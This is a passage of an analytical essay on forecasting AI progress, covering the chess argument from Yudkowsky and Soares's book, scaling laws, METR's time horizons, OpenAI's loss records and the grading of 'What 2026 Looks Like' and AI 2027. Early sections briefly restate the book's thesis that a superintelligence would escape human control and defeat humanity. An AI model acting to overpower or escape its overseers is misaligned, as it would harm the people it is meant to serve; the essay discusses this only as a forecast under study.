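The second number is unsurprisingly smaller. The moves of both players determine the result, so a consistent reasoner cannot be more uncertain about the result than about the complete game, a constraint similar to the conjunction rule. The large difference is specific to this example, and the 80 bits do not explain it. The player has the same two bits of uncertainty about each of RandomBlue's moves but expects RandomBlue to lose, so uncertainty about the moves does not indicate who will win. Forecasting the result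 requires separate evidence, which in chess comes from the ratings.

### Easy and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess argument to superintelligence. They write on the book's website that they could not predict Stockfish 17's moves, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same is true of AIs acting in the real world. The smarter the AI, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

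Their definition of intelligence has two halves, prediction and "steering". Prediction is guessing what one will observe before observing it, and steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Their example is again a drive to the airport, in which the driver steers successfully by finding a series of turns that ends there.

The distinction between easy and hard calls is roughly the same as that between a chess game's winner and its moves. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and lists several hard calls that the book leaves open, including when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need methods beyond today's language models, and which steps it would take to defeat humanity. He describes hard calls as essentially chaotic, because small changes in the world could drastically change the answer. Easy calls, he says, are about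 endpoints that a system settles into whatever path it takes.

The book's central easy call is Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, people will lose control of it and die. The chess argument supports only part of this prediction, that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win. It gives no reason to expect such a conflict. That depends on the AI's goals, and the book argues separately that they would lead to one.

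Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that the AI would need to be far above human level. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their fictional story about an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human", which wins because it can copy itself, think faster and work around the clock. The comparison with Stockfish fits this story less well, because the AI's advantage comes largely from speed and numbers, while Stockfish is a single opponent that wins by finding better moves.

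Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found varied examples. One is that someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. This prediction covers a program's moves as well as its results, and it was possible because wasting a queen makes winning much harder. Another is that if the laws of physics seem to allow something, somebody will eventually do it. One easy call turned out wrong. In 1972 almost anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke apart in the air, would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope.

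Quirk complains that the book, by comparing its predictions to physics, implies that they are almost as certain as a natural law. He suspects that even Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite that sure. His complaint is partly justified, because the outcomes in the physical examples and the chess example are predictable for different reasons.

### Averaging and steering

An ice cube in hot water melts without anything trying to melt it, because there are so many molecules that the differences between their paths cancel out. Coin tosses work the same way. Someone who tosses a fair coin 10,000 times has 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the sequence, but can be more than 99.99% sure of getting between 4,800 and 5,200 heads.

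The lottery differs slightly because there is only one draw and nothing to average. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million combinations and only one wins the jackpot. As with the ice cube, though, the predicted outcome covers nearly all the possibilities. Almost every ticket loses, and the ice has melted in almost every arrangement the water molecules could reach. In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader compared predictions about entropy, the physical quantity behind melting, to being 99.9999% sure of an outcome that includes 99.9999% of all possible states.

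Steering can make an outcome predictable even if it would hardly ever happen by chance. A car that turned at random at every intersection would be very unlikely to reach the airport before the flight left. A player who chose random legal moves would almost never beat a grandmaster.

The two kinds of prediction also require different knowledge. Commenters on the same post discussed a pinball machine, where nobody can follow the ball's path but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. One commenter pointed out that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict this. But as the random opponent shows, the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win. Yudkowsky also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

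An obstacle shows the difference between the two. If someone covers the hole in the pinball machine, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, but if the police close a road to the airport, the friend takes another one and Yudkowsky hardly needs to change his prediction.

A prediction based on averaging fails when the events share a cause. If all 10,000 tosses use the same bent coin, more tosses won't bring the share of heads closer to half. Vinge's four routes had this weakness, since three of them depended largely on better hardware. A prediction based on steering can still hold after a lot of bad luck, but it fails if the forecaster has mistaken the agent's goal or if an equally capable opponent is steering toward a different outcome.

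The claim that a superintelligence would get its way is a prediction about steering. The claim that AI will keep improving is harder to classify. Thousands of researchers are trying to improve it, and when one method fails they look for another, as the driver does when a road is closed. But they work for rival companies, no single agent directs the field, and there is no record of past games from which to calculate a rating. Predicting the pace of AI progress therefore requires other evidence, such as how regular that progress has been so far.

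## The case from trends: regular totals, irregular single results

By 1989 chess programs had been getting steadily stronger for about two decades. That year the chess master David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Luke Muehlhauser reports their 43 answers in a 2013 essay for MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works. One participant named the right year, 1997. Thirteen expected the win between 1992 and 1995, 28 between 1998 and 2056 (eleven of them in 2010 or later), and one said never. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made his prediction by extending the trend in the programs' strength, and he was almost exactly right.

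A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing how the winning program will work. Suppose the best program is 320 rating points below the champion, and the best program's rating rises 40 points a year. If that continues, a program will match the champion in eight years, whichever team writes it.

The poll is only one case, and people remember it because the extrapolation worked. Muehlhauser thought chess might be the only part of software with a trend as robust as Moore's law over several decades. But he also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied a large collection of pundits' political predictions and found that simple extrapolation was hard to beat.

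Single discoveries are much harder to forecast. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a third, more obscure result. Mathematicians proved the third result first, within a few years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote his essay in 2013.

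Trend forecasters accept that nobody can say which AI model will come next or what it will be good at. But they argue that some totals and averages, taken over many tasks or many companies, still move regularly enough to extrapolate. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

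The first of these models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. A line rising from there by 14 points a year reaches 153.2 on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored 154.0, according to Epoch AI. In between, the record passed from OpenAI to Google and back with little effect on the trend. The close match illustrates the regularity but isn't a successful forecast, because Epoch AI drew the line after the fact.

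### Scaling laws

The most regular trends in AI come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a text is the model's *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity. The loss would be 0.92 if the model gave every correct token a 40% probability, and 0.69 if it gave each one 50%.

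A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. For computation alone it has the form

$$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $L_0$ is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate $a$, $b$ and $L_0$ from models they have already trained.

Suppose that $L_0$ is 1.5, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, with computation counted in multiples of what a small test model needed. The test model then has a loss of 2.50. A model with ten times the computation has a loss of

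$$1.5 + 10^{-0.1} \approx 2.29$$

With a hundred times the computation the loss is 2.13, and with a thousand times it is 2.00. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor, so the gains shrink from 0.21 to 0.16 to 0.13.

A company can use such a curve to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe earlier experiments in which losses stayed close to the fitted curve over several orders of magnitude. They think this reliability encourages companies to invest in larger models.

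Longer forecasts are riskier, partly because nobody knows the floor. Suppose a forecaster has the first three losses from the example but wrongly assumes a floor of 1.0. A curve through the first and third points misses the second by less than 0.01, which would be easy to dismiss as noise. But the curve's prediction is too low by 0.02 at a thousand times the computation (1.98 instead of 2.00) and by 0.11 at a million times (1.64 instead of 1.75).

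The formula also contains no dates. To forecast the loss of models in 2028, someone would have to predict how much computation companies will use by then and whether they will find better training methods that change the constants.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

We can infer little about what a model can do from its loss. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. In their three examples, a model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

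Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version did so 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%. Among a group of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

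Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can jump while the overall average changes slowly. They admit it isn't clear when or why the jumps happen.

The scoring method could explain part of the jump in addition scores. Suppose a three-digit answer counts only if all three digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time, independently, will score 0.8%. At 43% per digit it will score 8%, and at 93% it will score 80%. The score would then rise much more abruptly than the accuracy per digit. Someone who knew the accuracy per digit at each model size might have predicted the jump, but only after choosing to study addition.

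Forecasters often have no scores to extrapolate because nobody has thought of testing for an ability. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the same combination, giving the losses of OpenAI's models on a body of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From 0.99 to 0.76, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%.

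Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Yudkowsky and Pachocki agree that particular abilities are hard to predict from the loss, though Pachocki still considers it the best single guide to general progress.

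### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly than loss does, but few last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each test, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated those for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading-comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016.

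METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, got round this by measuring tasks in human working time. Its researchers combined three sets of mostly software tasks. The easiest are 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which this chance is 50% is the model's *time horizon*. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

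Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, as IEEE Spectrum reported. After METR revised its tasks and added newer models, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. The horizon would grow 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second. Epoch AI found a smaller change in METR's data, a 40% acceleration from October 2024, which would mean doubling every five months. Estimates of the current rate evidently depend a good deal on which models are included and when the fitted growth rate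 is allowed to change.

The individual measurements are even less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limits. The low end is barely above the estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes that AXRP reports for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy" and that "we really mean it".

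The long-run trend is much less sensitive to this noise. The increase from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.6's twelve hours is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, so the average doubling time is 4.7 months. At the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, the average would be 5.6 months, and at the high end, 66 hours, it would be 3.5 months. A 13-fold range in the single result therefore produces only a 1.6-fold range in the doubling time, which is probably the best argument for trusting trends over single results. But a forecast that started from GPT-4 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have given about two hours for February 2026, which is below the whole interval.

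In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also pointed out that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. METR's *Notes* give another reason for caution, which is that its researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

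These objections mostly concern what a 16-hour horizon means, and a measure can exaggerate every model's ability and still show the right growth rate. Naam disputes the growth rate itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI to argue that the length of real tasks that models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence against a trend several years long. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do most of a company's work.

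### The break in OpenAI's loss record

The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 allow a stricter test, because they cover 13 models on one fixed body of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Someone who had extended the first line would have correctly predicted that the loss would keep falling, but would have expected the drop from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 to take about five years.

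The first line was not very regular either. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zvi notes little further change up to GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

The break doesn't by itself refute the scaling law, which relates loss to computation and not to time. In the formula, the speed at which loss falls is

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = b\,(L - L_0)\,\frac{d \ln C}{dt}$$

so it depends on the distance to the floor and on how fast the logarithm of computation grows. If computation grows by the same percentage every year, the loss should fall more and more slowly as it nears the floor. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the same constants, the logarithm would have to grow at least seven times as fast. A company that had been doubling its computation every year would have to start multiplying it by $2^7$, or 128. It would be easier to explain the break if OpenAI had barely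 increased its pretraining before 2026, or if its methods had improved a lot.

The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks both are true. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computation available. Pachocki's explanation is compatible with this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation and less to automation, though he adds that AI made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models.

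These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its models' loss should soon fall more slowly again, but if AI is increasingly designing its successors, the fast rate could last or even rise. A few months of data can't show which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

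Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons with GPT-4. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

Loss also missed most of the progress that came before the break. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He points out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's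 version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Anyone who followed only the loss between 2023 and 2025 would have thought OpenAI's models were hardly improving, even though their capability scores were rising quickly.

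Capability scores have also departed from their trends. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR later studied progress inside Anthropic, including unreleased models, and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The interval for that estimate was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

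### Choosing a trend in advance

A measure that moved smoothly is easy to find in hindsight. Muehlhauser wrote that a measure could forecast human-level AI only if its progress was predictable enough to extrapolate and a given level robustly implied that such AI had arrived. As far as he knew in 2013, nobody had found such a measure. Chess ratings had met both conditions for Levy's narrower question, because the world champion had a rating on the same scale. Pretraining loss clearly fails the second condition. The time horizon does better because it is expressed in human work, but nobody knows what horizon on METR's software tasks would correspond to doing every kind of mental work.

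Trend forecasters address the first condition by testing the curves. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress on three of the measures had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which Epoch AI built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not accelerate.

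That explanation also weakens another check that forecasters use, which is whether different measures agree. If companies train their models on the kinds of task that most benchmarks contain, progress on several benchmarks can speed up at the same time for that reason alone. Agreement among three measures is then weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems.

Testing a curve on left-out data can show that it fits the past badly, but the left-out data are also from the past. In December 2025 the test would probably have favoured a slow, steady fall in OpenAI's loss, because the trend did not break until two months later. Outsiders could not have run the test, because OpenAI had not published the figures.

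Forecasters can allow for this by assuming that future rates will change about as much as past ones did. They would then give a wide range for the pace of progress but stay fairly confident of its direction. The record supports that policy so far, but every break described here was an acceleration, so we can't tell from it how large a slowdown might be. Muehlhauser lists possible causes of a slowdown, including Moore's law ending, easy discoveries running out, and people deciding not to build machines more powerful than themselves.

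## The case for forecasting in detail: Kokotajlo's scenarios

A forecaster who extends a trend can leave out the events along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, tries to include them. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay forecasting AI developments year by year from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025 he and four co-writers published AI 2027, a longer scenario written in much the same way. Together the two scenarios contain dozens of claims about technology, business and politics, and many of the dates they give have now passed.

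### Writing one year at a time

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023, and continued in this way to 2026. He says he had to make up a lot to reach the level of detail he wanted. He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible.

Choosing the most plausible next year each time doesn't always produce the most plausible story. Suppose the first year could go in two ways, A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance. The most likely second year has a 25% chance after A and a 90% chance after B. A writer who picks the most likely year each time will choose A and end up with a two-year story that has a 15% chance (0.60 × 0.25), although the most likely story starting with B has a 36% chance (0.40 × 0.90). The AI Futures Project partly guarded against this when writing AI 2027. The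 team wrote the scenario period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might go, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Kokotajlo said that one benefit of writing stories is that details expose gaps. A writer may find that every step towards an outcome he thought absurd makes sense, or that an outcome he thought likely has plot holes he can't fix.

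Writing in detail also raises new questions. Once huge numbers of people in Kokotajlo's story were talking to chatbots, he had to decide what the chatbots would say when users asked whether they had feelings. He says he would not have thought of the question otherwise. He predicted that companies would at first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that the market would then push them towards more interesting replies. Companies did start with denials and have since taken different approaches. Anthropic, for example, has put a lot of effort into Claude's character. But Collier thought the companies' ideologies explained these differences better than the market did, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

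His other reason is that people who argue in abstractions often talk past each other. Two people can disagree for a long time about whether AI "takeoff" will be fast or slow without noticing that they mean different things by the word. If each writes a story, they can at least see where the stories differ.

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a single claim, as the conjunction rule implies, and that anyone who writes one will get "a whole ton of things wrong". He recommends scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts of single events. Some made-up numbers show why a wrong story can still be informative. Suppose a scenario makes 35 independent claims, each with a 60% chance of coming true. Its author should expect about 21 of them to be right, but the chance that all of them are is

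$$0.6^{35} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 58 million. Finding a mistake in such a scenario therefore tells us almost nothing about how good it is. We have to count how many claims held up, and ask how hard they were to get right.

### How "What 2026 Looks Like" fared

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for 2022 to 2024. The grader listed every claim about those years that seemed to be a meaningful prediction and scored it 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that people generally knew it already, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but in line with a trend, and 5 that there had been no trend to go on.

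| Year | Claims | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals here are sums of the yearly rows. The post's own totals for the last two kinds of result are 8 and 6, perhaps because the grader added two claims late and forgot to update the totals.

Just over half of the claims were right and a fifth were wrong. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Accuracy should decline somewhat as a forecast looks further ahead, and early mistakes also carry over because each year of the story builds on the last.

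The record looks a little less impressive once difficulty is taken into account. The grader multiplied each claim's correctness score by its difficulty score, and the average product was 3.37 out of 10. Dividing that by the average correctness score, 1.43, gives an average difficulty of about 2.4 for what Kokotajlo got right, with half-right claims counting half. That is between "experts agreed" and "speculative but in line with a trend". Every claim the grader marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo evidently did best where other people or existing trends already suggested the answer. But a grader in 2025 may have underrated how strange some of the claims looked in 2021.

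The scoring system comes from a report by the research firm Arb, in which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged only 0.82 for correctness. The grader cites this score for comparison but admits that the comparison is unfair. Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

The whole exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search here and there. Some claims were too vague to score well, such as "the hype is building" for 2022. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and was therefore not a neutral reader, though Lifland did not check all of them. (The published average of 1.43 doesn't match the table either, which gives 1.34.)

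One of the claims that most impressed the grader was Kokotajlo's forecast that the largest training run in 2024 would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The grader first compared this with a model that had used $3.5 \times 10^{24}$, less than a tenth as many. A reader suggested xAI's Grok-2 instead, at $3 \times 10^{25}$, which puts the forecast within a factor of two. How accurate the forecast looks depends on which model the grader chooses, although the largest run is clearly the right one to use.

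Another favourite was the claim that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. Careful readers can evidently grade this claim in opposite ways, since Collier counts it as a miss. Collier's reason is that companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo did not dispute it.

#### The right order by a different route

Kokotajlo's best prediction was probably a sequence of steps, which he worked out by asking what people could obviously do next with the technology they had. In 2021, models could predict text, and developers could train them to hold conversations as chatbots. The chatbots could then write "notes to self" to work towards better answers, as reasoning models now do. After that, several models could call on one another and check one another's work, in what he called bureaucracies and developers now call multi-agent systems. These steps came in the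 order he predicted and at roughly the times he predicted, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

He was less successful at predicting how developers would build agents, meaning AIs that can browse the web, use a computer and work on their own for long periods. He correctly expected good agents in 2025, but he thought companies would create them by training language models on games, and he picked Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Companies instead used mathematics, programming and web-research problems. Meta built a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, in 2022, but general-purpose agents did not develop from it.

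Kokotajlo's second mistake about video games was to imagine that the AI assistants of 2026 would play them with their users. He had not worked out how much computation a model needs to process fast-moving images, or how little extra money a company would earn from this feature. Both mistakes fit the view that outcomes are easier to foresee than paths, since the assistants arrived anyway. But a reader who had invested in game-playing AI because of the story would have been disappointed.

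For 2024, Kokotajlo predicted that the chip shortage would end because the industry would have built lots of new factories. The grader found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed capable of making chips for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

#### Propaganda and a divided internet

His worst misses were about society. He expected AI-written propaganda and AI-assisted censorship to increase greatly from 2024. In his scenario, by 2026 people with different ideologies use separate parts of the internet, each with its own technology, including one run by a coalition of Mormons. None of this happened on nearly the scale he described. For example, many left-wing users still post on Twitter even though Elon Musk bought it.

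Kokotajlo explains that he had extrapolated a political trend. In 2021, large technology companies seemed to him to be using their moderation rules to favour the left. He assumed they would soon use AI the same way, and that their opponents would leave and build their own platforms. Instead, the companies became less inclined to favour the left, and some changed sides.

Kokotajlo is still unsure how much effect the propaganda has had. The people who run bot networks don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be negligible, or could be as large as he predicted without anybody noticing. That makes this prediction much harder to score than the one about a divided internet, since people would notice a separate Mormon internet.

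How broad Kokotajlo's predictions were doesn't explain which ones failed. His prediction that "AI propaganda will surge" included no company or number, so many different events could have made it true, yet it failed. His figure for the largest training run was far more specific and nearly right.

### How AI 2027 is doing

AI 2027 uses invented names for the company OpenBrain, its models Agent-0, Agent-1 and Agent-2, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to improve its training methods 50% faster than it could without AI. During 2027 its AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything.

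In April 2025 the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI to arrive, but most of them had later medians, meaning the dates by which they thought it more likely than not to exist, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-writer Scott Alexander, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. On that reading, the writers gave about an 80% chance to something slower, so they should have expected reality to fall behind the scenario.

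In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They measured how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning that reality had kept up. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
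|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The average combines very different results, as the table shows. The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the team published the scenario, and it then rose by 2.5 points rather than the 13 they expected. Revenue slightly beat the forecast. Progress on time horizons at an 80% success rate ran at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central forecast but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

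The slowest indicator was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Since publication the team had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting value. Uplift is not measured directly, and its poor grade partly reflects the team's revised estimate for early 2025.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, which the team thought was too many.

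A pace can be converted into a new date. The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, so an event that it places at time $T$ should happen at

$$T' = 2025.25 + \frac{T - 2025.25}{p}$$

if the pace $p$ stays the same. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year. At a pace of 65%, coding automation moves to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. With 58% the second date would be the end of 2029, and with 84% it would be mid-2028. The choice of average alone thus moves the forecast by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected growth in computing power to slow down, which pushed their own estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

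Small delays are easy to describe in flattering or unflattering ways. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and called the scenario substantially vindicated because reality was only a month behind. The scenario was only about four months old in August, so a month's delay made progress 20–25% slower than predicted, as one reader pointed out. The reader also noted that some scores were still a few points short.

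#### From 65% to 75%, and then ahead

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and the way of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The rise from 65% may not all reflect faster progress, because the team also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also stopped grading DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data.

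The team thought its largest error was about public attention. It had expected AI to become more important to the public, but the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no change. The team wondered whether it had picked a bad survey, since AI seemed to its members a much bigger topic than a year before. In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so he trusted the survey more. One team member agreed that outsiders should trust it too, but suggested leaving public attention out of the average, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people have heard of it. Leaving it out is reasonable if the average is meant to predict when AI will reach some capability, but would make the average too generous as a grade for the scenario, which also described society.

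Revenue grew much faster than in the scenario. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain, its leading company, revenue of $35 billion for 2026. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project said the scenario had the company reaching $55 billion that year in annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July and was on course to exceed $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026).

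The invented name helped here, because any company could make the forecast come true. In February the team had compared OpenBrain's revenue with OpenAI's, while Anthropic had ended 2025 at only about $9 billion. If the scenario had named OpenAI, OpenAI itself would have had to reach $55 billion.

In November the slowest indicator moved ahead of the scenario. METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which the scenario does not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their mathematical model. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI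 researchers at some point in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

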